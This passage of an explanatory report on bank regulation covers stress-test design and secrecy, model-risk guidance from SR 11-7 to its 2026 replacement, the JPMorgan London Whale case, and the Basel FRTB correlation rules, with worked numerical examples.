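| Most likely fatal rise in unemployment | 8 points | 6.8 points |
| Chance of losing more than $20 billion | about 1 in 260,000 | about 1 in 4,200 |

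So a bank that used too low a correlation could find the right scenarios and then dismiss them as too unlikely to matter. The method is still useful when the correlation is unknown, since a bank can decide that a combination of events would make it fail and guard against it without agreeing on how likely it is. An operator of AI agents could likewise start from the loss of most of its fleet.

### Checking detailed results with a simple model

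In a bottom-up test, each bank runs the scenario through its own detailed models and reports the results. The bank knows its loans best, but it also has a reason to be optimistic. In a top-down test, a supervisor applies one simpler model to every bank.

*Assessing Financial Stability* (2016), by Hirtle, Kovner, Vickery and Bhanot, describes CLASS (Capital and Loss Assessment under Stress Scenarios), a top-down model built at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that uses only public data. For each type of loan, a regression predicts this quarter's loss rate from last quarter's rate and economic variables such as unemployment or house prices. Similar equations predict income. The model adds up these predictions quarter by quarter and applies simple rules for taxes, dividends and growth to project the capital of each of about 200 large banks over time.

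Run on past data, CLASS showed the banking system's capital shortfall under stress starting to grow four years before the crisis and peaking at the end of 2008. This result partly reflects hindsight, because the equations were fitted to data that include the crisis.

CLASS is a useful check on the detailed models but too coarse to replace them. It applies much the same sensitivities to every bank, so it can miss one that has lent to unusually risky borrowers. If a bank projects a 4 percent loss on its mortgages and CLASS projects 7 percent, the bank may have safer borrowers or an optimistic model, and the supervisor can ask for the evidence. Agreement between the two is less informative, because both use the same scenario and often the same years of data, and so can miss the same risk.

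### The dispute over secrecy

Supervisors normally keep bank examinations confidential, but in 2009 they published stress test results for each bank to restore confidence. For years afterwards, the Federal Reserve published results and general descriptions of its models but not the full models. Secrecy and openness each have a serious drawback.

A bank can optimise against a model it can see. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10 percent in a real recession, but the supervisor's model projects 10 percent for one and 6 percent for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected loss by $400 million without becoming any safer. If every large bank does the same, they all end up with the loans whose risk the model understates, so the test has made their losses more correlated.

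When the Federal Reserve proposed in 2017 to disclose more about its stress-test models, it warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the supervisor's model instead of developing their own and then miss the same risks. Its notice on the resulting 2019 changes also acknowledged the concern that disclosure could let banks "reverse-engineer the stress test". The Fed decided to release more detail about the models without publishing them in full.

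Outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a secret model, and a mistake affects every bank's requirement. Banks also complained that they could not plan for requirements that changed each year for reasons they could not see. The GAO (2024), the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed 12 banks, some of which wanted more information about the tests. According to a supporting statement that the Federal Reserve (2025) released with its later proposals, openness would build confidence in the test's fairness and produce feedback that improves the models.

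That feedback will probably be lopsided, because banks have much more reason to point out errors that raise their requirements than errors that lower them. Academics and advocacy groups could supply the missing criticism, but they have less data and less money at stake.

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would make the stress test more transparent, citing legal changes (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Banking groups sued the Fed the same month. In October 2025 the Fed requested comment (2025) on its models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios.

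If regulators publish a scenario in advance, banks could sell the assets it would hit hardest before the date on which the test records their portfolios. A Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo proposed moving that date from 31 December to 30 September to allow time for public comment. The earlier date should also limit such sales, provided that the scenario is published after it.

The Federal Reserve finalised the 2026 scenarios in February. They were close to the draft, though a Federal Reserve memo described smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities. The Federal Reserve (2026) also kept existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models, which meant that the 2026 test did not affect capital requirements. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June results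 than in any test since the 2020 reform. This result alone does not show whether the banks were safer or the test was milder.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board adopted the main changes by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). It must now invite comment every year on the scenarios and on significant changes to the models. Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks a year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count (Anadolu Ajansı, *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, 2026). If the two shocks differ enough, a bank will find it harder to arrange its trades around either of them.

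From 2028, the buffer will also depend on the average of two years' results. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about 50 percent without much effect on their overall level. Averaging alone would halve the swings if each year's result were unrelated to the last. But averaging also delays the response to new risk. If a bank's result worsens from 3 to 5 percent because it has taken more risk, its buffer rises only to 4 percent in the first year.

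Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, wanted supervisors to stop using the test to set capital and keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, but supervisors would need another way to make them hold capital against the weaknesses it finds.

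Even with the earlier snapshot, banks can adapt to the published models. Scenarios change every year, but a model may stay in use for several, which gives banks time to build up the loans whose losses it underestimates.

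## 2011–2026: guidance on managing model risk

Capital formulas and stress tests both depend on models, and a bank can undo either reform by building a bad model or misusing a good one. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers how banks should check and use models of every kind. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its number at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

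### Models, model risk and effective challenge

SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be based entirely on judgment, as long as the output is a number. The definition therefore covers both a VaR calculation and a forecast of mortgage losses that uses correlations chosen by judgment.

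Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. For example, a bank's model is wrong if it estimates default correlation from years of rising house prices, and a bank misuses a sound model of corporate defaults by applying it to mortgages. Misuse can also develop gradually and unintentionally, as markets or customers change and the model stays the same.

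The main remedy is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It has three conditions:

- **Incentives.** Reviewers should be separate from the people who build the model, and their pay should not suffer when they find a fault.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to follow the model and enough knowledge of the business to see where it will break.
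- **Influence.** They need the authority, or the backing of senior managers, to make the developers act.

The people who use a model every day can challenge it too, but the agencies did not want banks to rely on them. Users rarely complain about a result that favors them, and they may conclude that a model is safe because its results look good. (The Federal Reserve now faces a similar problem with banks' comments on its stress-test models.)

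### Validation

Validation is the set of checks that puts effective challenge into practice. It has three parts.

Reviewers first assess whether a model is conceptually sound, ideally before the bank uses it. They examine its assumptions and data, compare it with alternatives, and vary its inputs, several at a time and up to extreme values. For a model of mortgage defaults, they would ask whether the data include a slump and how much the estimated loss changes if the correlation is 0.6 instead of 0.2.

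Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. Staff verify that the data feeds and code still work, and the agencies warned that spreadsheets are especially prone to error. Staff also compare the model with a benchmark, such as a second model or outside data, and investigate any large difference. Agreement is evidence in the model's favor, but the agencies cautioned against relying on it too much. Staff should also track how often people override the model, because frequent overrides suggest that it needs repair.

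The last part, outcomes analysis, compares forecasts with what happened. In back-testing, the bank makes this comparison over a period it did not use to build the model. For VaR, it counts the days on which losses exceeded the forecast and checks whether they cluster. Three such days in one week suggest that the model misses some dependence between them, even if the total count for the year is right.

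Back-testing works poorly for the rare joint losses that matter most for correlation. When a bank has too little data to validate a model properly, SR 11-7 tells it to document the gap, inform senior managers and add other controls, such as limits on the model's use. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves each bank to decide how tight the limits should be.

### Conservatism and shared assumptions

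A bank that is unsure of a model can lean towards caution by using harsher inputs, adjusting the output upwards or holding extra capital. The agencies approved of this in general but also explained unusually well how it goes wrong.

Picking an extreme point on a modeled distribution is not cautious if the distribution is wrong. In the earlier example of a fleet of 1,000 agents, an operator who assumes that failures are independent and prepares for a one-in-a-million day will prepare for 28 failures. But the common shock takes down all 1,000 agents about once in three years.

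An assumption that is cautious for one portfolio can also be reckless for another. Assuming a high correlation, for example, understates the risk to a bank whose positions offset each other. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, using methods such as sensitivity tests. They added that banks can use a large safety margin as an excuse not to fix the model, and that users may start to ignore results they consider exaggerated.

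The guidance covers correlated error under the term "aggregate model risk". It says banks should consider the risk from all their models together, because models can feed into each other or rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. Suppose a bank uses one house-price forecast to set mortgage terms, value mortgage securities and estimate its losses in a recession. If the forecast is too optimistic, the bank lends too much, overpays for securities and holds too little capital at the same time.

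Banks can use a model inventory to find links between models. The inventory is a firm-wide list of each model's purpose, inputs and underlying components, so searching a good one would find every model that uses the same house-price forecast. The guidance also expected senior managers to report to the board on aggregate model risk, and internal auditors to check how well the bank managed it.

But the agencies gave no method for measuring it. A team that validates models one at a time can approve every model that shares a flaw, particularly if the team's benchmarks have the same flaw.

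### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase provided an early test of these principles. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, ran a portfolio of credit derivatives from London. One trader there held positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

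The portfolio combined bets that some companies' credit would weaken with bets that others' would hold up, so its measured risk depended on how well the two sides offset each other. In the first quarter of 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

In January the office's VaR rose so far that the whole bank exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row. JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month it switched the office to a new VaR model, which the office itself had developed, and the reported risk roughly halved. The bank first told investors that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model, which gave an average of $129 million.

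The new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. JPMorgan's investigators later found a mistake in how the model calculated changes in default risk and in correlation. The formula should have divided each change by the average of the old and new values, but instead divided it by their sum. A move from 100 to 110 came out as 4.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent. The investigators thought this had probably halved the volatility the model measured.

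JPMorgan had a model review group, so it had the form of effective challenge. The group noticed the manual process and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate that process, which never happened. It also asked for only limited back-testing. More might have helped, since JPMorgan reported VaR at 95 percent, a level that losses should exceed on one day in 20. If losses follow a normal distribution and VaR is half the proper size, they exceed it on about one day in five. Two months of daily results would usually be enough to show the difference.

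Influence seems to have been the weakest of the three conditions. The reviewers found a real problem but could not, or did not, make the office fix it. Incentives were also poor, because the office that built the model was eager for a lower number.

The bank was already calculating a second risk estimate, the one-year comprehensive risk measure that Basel 2.5 introduced for correlation trading. According to the Senate report, this measure projected in February 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figures as "garbage", noting that they were two to three times as high as earlier ones. The portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion.

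The match is partly luck. A loss of that size should have happened only once in 1,000 years, so suffering it within months suggests that even this estimate was too low. The traders also added to their positions after February.

The figure was still useful, though inexact. Under the usual normal-distribution formula, a VaR of $67 million scales to a loss of about $2 billion over a year at 99.9 percent confidence, and one of $129 million to about $3.8 billion. These conversions are rough because VaR covered the whole office and left out most default risk. But a benchmark estimate three times as high as the one from the bank's main model is the kind of discrepancy that banks are supposed to investigate under SR 11-7.

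From January to April the office breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times, and its managers mostly responded by raising the limits or blaming the risk measures. The Senate investigators also criticized the OCC for not following up on reports it had received of the breaches and the new VaR model.

Bad models caused only part of the loss. The positions were too big to sell quickly, other traders bet against them, and the London traders hid losses by overvaluing what they held. With a correct VaR, the office would at least have stayed over its limit while the portfolio was still growing.

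### The British version

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23 in May 2023 and brought it into force a year later. The guidance follows SR 11-7 closely and applies to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. Its five principles cover the identification and risk ranking of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from models that perform badly. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility.

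The British definition of a model covers qualitative outputs as well as numbers, which makes it easier to apply to a system that produces text or makes decisions.

### The American replacement of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and issued much shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC published the same text with Bulletin 2026-13, which also withdrew the handbook its examiners had used for model risk.

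| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods based on theory | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Conditions of effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence |
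| Margins of conservatism | Allowed, with warnings | No guidance |
| Aggregate model risk | Definition, inventory, duties for managers, board and auditors | Definition and inventory |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if it uses many complex models or does unusual business. The larger change is that the guidance has less force, because the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of models makes it unsafe.

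The wording of the definition of aggregate model risk is almost unchanged, and it still includes the reliance of several models on common assumptions, data or methods. But most of the related provisions are gone. Senior managers no longer have a stated duty to report on aggregate risk to the board, and auditors no longer have one to examine it.

The new guidance also lets a bank do little more than list and monitor a model it classifies as immaterial. This saves work, but classifying models one at a time can miss aggregate risk. Fifty immaterial models can do serious damage together if they all depend on one faulty data feed.

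A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text or code, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. A bank's general risk management should determine the controls for the excluded systems.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. There was no clear sign of the request by early December.

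In November the OCC (2026) acted alone and gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new name for AI under a recent executive order. The framework suggests stricter controls where the possible consequences of failure are greater, however sophisticated the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework also covers testing, suppliers and independent challenge.

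However, the OCC adds that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and that the framework does not imply that banks must aggregate their AI risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The guidance that recommends assessing shared risks therefore does not cover a bank's fleet of agents on one model, and the framework that does cover the fleet does not require the bank to aggregate those risks.

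Even so, by June examiners were asking about banks' use of AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

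### Is lighter guidance enough?

The first argument for a lighter regime is that a small bank with a few standard models gains little from validating them every year and could spend the time on larger risks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate their models annually.

SR 11-7 was also a poor fit for language models. It assumes that a model produces an estimate that the bank can later compare with an outcome. An agent that answers customers or writes code often produces no such estimate, and its supplier may change it before the next yearly review. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rigid use of the old guidance was slowing careful adoption of such models, and reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change.

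The same article criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank controls its agents, but the bank can't know in advance which answer will satisfy them. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks have to manage these risks with or without guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried because examiners already have some tools they can use.

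*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that these policies could hinder oversight of AI-related risks.

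The London Whale case can support either side. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan adopted its new VaR model, and it did not stop the bank, so stricter wording may achieve little. But JPMorgan's reviewers lacked influence more than insight, and a reviewer who can tell a trading desk that the supervisor will object has more influence than one who can only cite good practice. On that reading, the promise not to criticize banks weakens effective challenge, and it probably matters more than the shorter text.

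Neither version deals with a model that many banks share. Under both, "aggregate" refers to the models within one bank, and each bank should validate its own use of a supplier's product. Hundreds of banks below $30 billion could buy the same credit model and each reasonably treat it as a minor risk. If the model underestimates losses in a recession, it will do so at all of them in the same year.

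## 2012–2019: expected shortfall and prescribed correlation scenarios

The Basel Committee knew when it published Basel 2.5 in 2009 that the new trading rules did not fix everything, and in May 2012 it put more radical changes out for comment. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) explains why they were needed. VaR did not measure how large losses could become in the tail. The pre-crisis rules assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any trading position within ten days, which proved false in the crisis. Banks with approved models got generous credit for diversification, although its benefits "can disappear in times of stress".

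The standard charge for a portfolio could also be so much higher than the modelled one that supervisors had no credible way to withdraw a bank's permission to use a poor model. The Committee set out to write a standard formula that any bank could fall back on.

The Basel Committee issued the new rules in January 2016, revised them after complaints about their calibration, and completed them in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Bankers call the rules the FRTB, after the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. Every bank with a significant trading book has to calculate its capital requirement with the standard formula, though supervisors can allow individual trading desks to use the bank's own model instead. Securitised products always go through the standard formula, so the rules drop the comprehensive risk measure for correlation trading.

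### Expected shortfall at 97.5 percent

Under the new rules, a bank's model must calculate expected shortfall at 97.5 percent, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. This single figure, calibrated to a year of stress, replaces the sum of ordinary and stressed VaR, which double counted risk.

The worst 2.5 percent of 250 days is about six days. Suppose one portfolio's six worst losses are $10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 million, and another's are $60, 30, 8, 7, 6 and 5 million. VaR at 99 percent, taken as the third-worst loss, is $8 million for both. Expected shortfall, the average of the six losses, is $7.5 million for the first portfolio and $19.3 million for the second. The second might belong to a bank that sells protection against market crashes, earning a small premium on most days and occasionally losing a lot. VaR gave banks an incentive to take this kind of risk, because the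 size of losses beyond the 99th percentile did not affect how much capital they had to hold.

For more ordinary portfolios, the switch makes little difference. If losses follow a normal distribution, expected shortfall at 97.5 percent is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 99 percent is 2.33. Even under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, expected shortfall is only 11 percent higher than VaR. Expected shortfall also still depends on which year of data is chosen. If the $60 million and $30 million days fall outside that year, the second portfolio looks as safe as the first.

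The Committee tightened the choice of year. A bank must search every 12-month period back to 2007 for the one in which its current portfolio would lose most. Some instruments have no prices from that far back, so the bank runs the search on a reduced set of risk factors (the prices, rates and spreads that drive its portfolio) and scales up the result:

ES = ES_R,S × max(ES_F,C / ES_R,C, 1)

R stands for the reduced set, F for the full set, S for the stress year and C for the current year. If the reduced set gives $60 million in the stress year and $20 million in the current year, and the full set gives $25 million in the current year, the stressed figure is 60 × 25/20, or $75 million. The reduced set has to account for at least 75 percent of the full set's figure.

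The Committee also dropped the ten-day assumption and sorted risk factors into five "liquidity horizons", from 10 days for the shares of large companies to 120 days for the least liquid factors. Risky corporate bonds get 60 days, which multiplies a ten-day loss by about √6, or 2.4.

### Three sets of correlations

In the standard formula, the Committee sets the correlations itself. A bank works out how much each position would lose if a risk factor moved by a prescribed amount, then combines these weighted losses with the square-root formula for two trading positions, extended to as many positions as it has. A position that would gain from the same move counts as a negative loss. The bank repeats the calculation three times, as the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* prescribes, because correlations may rise or fall in a crisis:

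- medium: ρ, the value in the rules
- high: the smaller of 1.25ρ and 100 percent
- low: the larger of 2ρ − 100 percent and 0.75ρ

It adds up the results for all types of risk under each scenario, and the largest of the three totals becomes the requirement.

The Committee set ρ at 60 percent for two foreign currencies, so the high value is 75 percent and the low value is 45 percent. The table shows a bank with a weighted loss of $10 million in each currency.

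| $ million | Low (45%) | Medium (60%) | High (75%) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns both currencies | 17.0 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Owns one, has bet against the other | 10.5 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 10.5 |

The high scenario sets the requirement for the bank that owns both currencies. The low scenario sets it for the hedged bank, whose two positions offset each other less when the currencies are less correlated. Nobody has to decide in advance whether overestimating or underestimating the correlation is more dangerous. Simply assuming a high correlation would have cut the hedged bank's requirement to $7.1 million.

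The low formula looks odd because the Committee revised its 2016 version, which set the low value at 0.75ρ. The rules set the correlation between 15-year and 20-year interest rates at 99 percent, so the 2016 low scenario cut it to about 74 percent, although two such similar rates hardly ever diverge that much. A bank with $100 million of weighted exposure to one rate and an equal bet against the other would have needed $72 million in capital. Under the revised formula, the low value is 98 percent and the requirement is $20 million. For correlations above 80 percent, the revised formula sets the low value as far below ρ as ρ is below 100 percent.

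The scenarios protect against only modest errors in the Committee's correlations. If all positions lose money in the same direction, multiplying ρ by 1.25 can raise the square of the requirement by at most 25 percent, and so the requirement itself by at most 12 percent. With 100 equal positions and a prescribed correlation of 0.2, the high scenario uses 0.25 and raises the requirement by 11 percent. If the true correlation is 0.6, the requirement should be 70 percent higher than it is at 0.2. Moody's had to double or triple some of its correlations after 2007, and an error on that scale would have far exceeded this margin.

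They also move every correlation in the same direction at once. Suppose the bank owned both currencies and also held, in another risk class, a hedged pair like the one in the table. Its totals under the three scenarios would be $27.5 million, $26.8 million and $25.8 million, so it would need the largest, $27.5 million. If correlations rose among currencies and fell in the other class, the bank would need $29.2 million for the two parts together.

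### Half the diversification credit

A bank's own model is free to estimate correlations within the rules on data, but the Committee limited how much the bank can gain from low correlations between broad classes of risk. There are five: interest rates, credit spreads, shares, currencies and commodities. The bank calculates expected shortfall for the whole portfolio and again for each class alone, holding the other risk factors constant. Its modelled requirement is

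IMCC = 0.5 × ES(all) + 0.5 × [ES(1) + … + ES(5)]

where IMCC is the "internally modelled capital charge". Take a bank with the following figures:

| | Expected shortfall, $ million |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | 40 |
| Credit spreads | 30 |
| Shares | 30 |
| Currencies | 20 |
| Commodities | 10 |
| Sum of the five | 130 |
| Whole portfolio, with the bank's correlations | 70 |
| IMCC | 100 |

The model implies a diversification credit of $60 million, and the formula allows the bank $30 million of it. No correlation estimate can reduce the IMCC below $65 million, half the sum, even if the bank's model shows the five classes cancelling out completely.

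This protects against a much larger error than the three correlation scenarios do. In the example, the bank could be entirely wrong about diversification between classes, and the IMCC would still cover 77 percent of the combined shortfall. But banks with real hedges must hold more capital as a result. For example, a bank might own a company's bonds and bet against its shares, which are in a different class. If each position has a shortfall of $30 million and the two together have a shortfall of $10 million, the requirement is $35 million, more than for either position alone.

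Within a risk class, the bank keeps the full credit for diversification, so the formula does not correct a model that underestimates how far corporate bonds fall together. The rules also require a multiplier of at least 1.5 on the average IMCC, which adds a general margin for error.

### Default correlations from ten years of data

A separate default risk charge replaced the incremental risk charge. Like its predecessor, it is based on a loss that the bank should exceed in only one year out of 1,000. It no longer covers downgrades, because expected shortfall already includes changes in credit spreads, but it adds shares, because a default usually wipes out their value.

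The main change for correlation is that a bank must now estimate default correlations from credit spreads or share prices over ten years, including a period of stress, instead of choosing its data freely. Its model must also include two types of systematic factor, such as one for the whole economy and another for an industry, so that a common shock can make many companies default together.

A bad year affects a ten-year correlation estimate more if prices moved more that year, because large moves carry more weight in the calculation. Suppose the correlation between two companies' share prices was 0.2 in nine calm years and 0.6 in the tenth. The ten-year correlation would be 0.24 if the prices moved by similar amounts throughout, and 0.40 if they moved three times as much in the bad year.

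These differences matter a great deal so far into the tail. In the Basel lending formula, a large pool of companies that each have a 1 percent chance of default would see the following default rates in the one-in-1,000 year:

| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies that default | 18% | 32% | 54% |

The ten-year rule prevents a bank from using only calm data, as the rating agencies did with mortgages, but the resulting estimate still averages good and bad years. Share prices are also only indirect evidence on defaults, and the rule does not specify the formula that relates the two. In 2013 the Committee was considering limits on the estimated correlations, which would have been a stronger safeguard, but the final standard regulates the data and the structure of the model and sets no minimum correlation.

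### Risk factors with too little data

Before the crisis, banks often guessed when they lacked data, and the guess could be favorable. The Committee now makes a bank hold more capital when it has too few prices for a risk factor. A risk factor counts as "modellable" only if the bank can find enough prices from actual trades or firm quotes. It needs at least 100 in the past year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four.

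The bank moves a factor that fails from the expected shortfall model to a separate stress-scenario charge. It estimates the loss over at least 20 days in a scenario at least as severe as the stressed expected shortfall. If it cannot design a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

The Committee also prescribes how to add up these losses. For most factors, the total for losses L₁, L₂ and so on is

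√[(0.6 × ΣL)² + 0.64 × ΣL²]

This amounts to a correlation of 0.36 between every pair. Ten factors with losses of $5 million each produce a charge of $32.6 million, compared with $15.8 million if they were uncorrelated and $50 million if they were perfectly correlated. A bank may assume zero correlation for company-specific risks only if it can show that no common factor is left in them. The charge is added to the IMCC, with no credit for diversification between the two.

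### Tests for each trading desk

Supervisors used to approve models for the whole bank. Under the new rules, each desk has to pass two tests, and a desk that fails must use the standard formula.

In back-testing, the desk compares its daily results with VaR. Regulators kept VaR for this purpose because a count of bad days is much easier to check than an average of rare losses. The desk fails if losses exceed its 99 percent VaR on more than 12 days in a year or its 97.5 percent VaR on more than 30. A correct model should produce about 2.5 and 6 such days respectively, so the limits are generous. With normally distributed losses, a desk whose VaR was half the proper size would still fail, because its losses would exceed its 99 percent VaR on about 31 days.

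The profit and loss attribution test checks whether the risk model contains the right risk factors. Banks usually have a detailed model to price their positions and a simpler one to measure risk. For each of 250 days, the desk calculates the gain or loss under both and compares the two series. It fails if the correlation between their rankings is below 0.7, or if their distributions differ too much. (Results just inside the limits bring a surcharge.)

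This test can expose a hidden assumption about correlation. If a risk model uses one factor for both a company's bonds and insurance against its default, it treats the two as perfectly correlated, so a desk that owns both appears to have no risk. But in the detailed prices, the gap between the bonds and the insurance changes every day.

Because a well-hedged desk has small daily gains and losses, minor differences between two sound models can make it fail the test. Neither test can show whether the model is accurate for a joint loss that occurs once in decades.

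### Objections and the 2019 revision

Banks complained that the 2016 rules required too much capital, that too many risk factors would fail the data test, and that good desks would fail the attribution test. In December 2017 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee asked it to review the calibration.

The Committee made substantial concessions. Besides changing the low-correlation scenario, it cut the prescribed moves in interest rates by about 30 percent and halved those in exchange rates. It also replaced the statistics in the attribution test and added the intermediate zone with a surcharge. The 2016 rules had added up the stress losses for most risk factors with too little data, which would have given the ten factors in the earlier example a charge of $50 million. The new formula reduced that charge by about a third.

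The Committee estimated that the 2016 version would have raised trading-book capital by a weighted average of about 40 percent over Basel 2.5. The 2019 version reduced that estimate to about 22 percent, with market risk at around 5 percent of banks' total risk-weighted assets. Some of the concessions corrected mistakes, most clearly the one on the low-correlation formula. The lower risk weights are harder to judge, because a smaller prescribed shock reduces capital for every bank, whether or not its hedges are sound.

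### Adoption by late 2026

The 2016 rules were due to take effect in 2019. The Committee's overseers moved the date to January 2022 when they asked for the recalibration, and the pandemic delayed it by another year. Canada and Japan have adopted the rules. The EU, the UK and the US have delayed adoption, partly because they are waiting for each other.

In the EU, the rules become binding on 1 January 2027, after two postponements. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced three years of relief in June 2026, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the Council. The legal text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), contains several measures that weaken the safeguards:

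- The attribution test becomes a monitoring tool, and a desk that fails it can keep its model.
- Two real prices a year are enough to make a risk factor modellable, but the fewer prices there are, the longer the liquidity horizon. A factor with ten prices gets 250/10 = 25 days, rounded up to 40.
- Banks multiply the main part of the standard formula by 0.9. For a portfolio with all its positions in one direction, this cancels almost exactly the most that the high-correlation scenario can add.
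- A bank whose requirement would rise can scale it back to the Basel 2.5 level until the end of 2029.

The last measure matters most, because it means the new correlation rules need not raise any EU bank's overall trading-book requirement before 2030. AFME (2026), which represents banks in European wholesale markets, welcomed it. The graded data test seems a better idea, since it still makes a bank hold more capital when prices are missing, but without the sudden jump between 23 and 24 prices. The Commission also raised one prescribed correlation, for carbon emission permits, and noted that this lowers capital requirements.

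In the UK, the standard formula applies from 1 January 2027 and internal models a year later, according to HM Treasury. The Prudential Regulation Authority proposed further changes in June 2026, in a consultation that closed on 18 September. PwC reports that these changes would make the attribution test a monitoring tool for three years and ease the data test for less liquid risk factors.

American regulators published a first version in 2023, and banks strongly opposed it. In March 2026 the agencies proposed a new one, which still builds on the fundamental review, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on final capital rules on 10 December.

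Few banks seem eager to use their own models under the new rules. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already have to comply, both chose the standard formula. The EU's relief has done little to change this (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*), and risk managers expect further reform to bring only a small increase in model use (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). For a bank that uses only the standard formula, the limit on diversification credit and the ten-year rule for default correlations have no effect, so the Committee's prescribed correlations are the main safeguard against correlation error.

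The standard formula adds up the requirements for different risk classes, so it gives no diversification credit between them. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reports that dealers in Europe now want a new correlation parameter that would provide some. To add one, regulators would have to choose a value for correlations between whole asset classes, which they currently avoid by adding up the requirements.

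## 2020–2025: how the reforms performed in real shocks

Between 2020 and 2023, financial firms went through a pandemic, a year in which shares and government bonds fell together, and a bank run faster than any before it. None of these was much like the 2008 crisis, on which regulators had based most of their reforms.

### Losses beyond VaR in March 2020

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, investors sold shares, company bonds, gold and for a while even US government bonds to raise cash. Bankers call a day on which losses exceed VaR an exception. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter, or 6.3 each. Accurate models at 99 percent confidence should produce five or six exceptions across nine banks in a quarter, about a tenth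 of that number.

The exceptions clustered in March and usually involved losses in several business lines at once. Credit desks contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions, interest-rate desks to 32, share desks to 20 and all other desks to 25. On average, more than two of these four business lines contributed to each exception.

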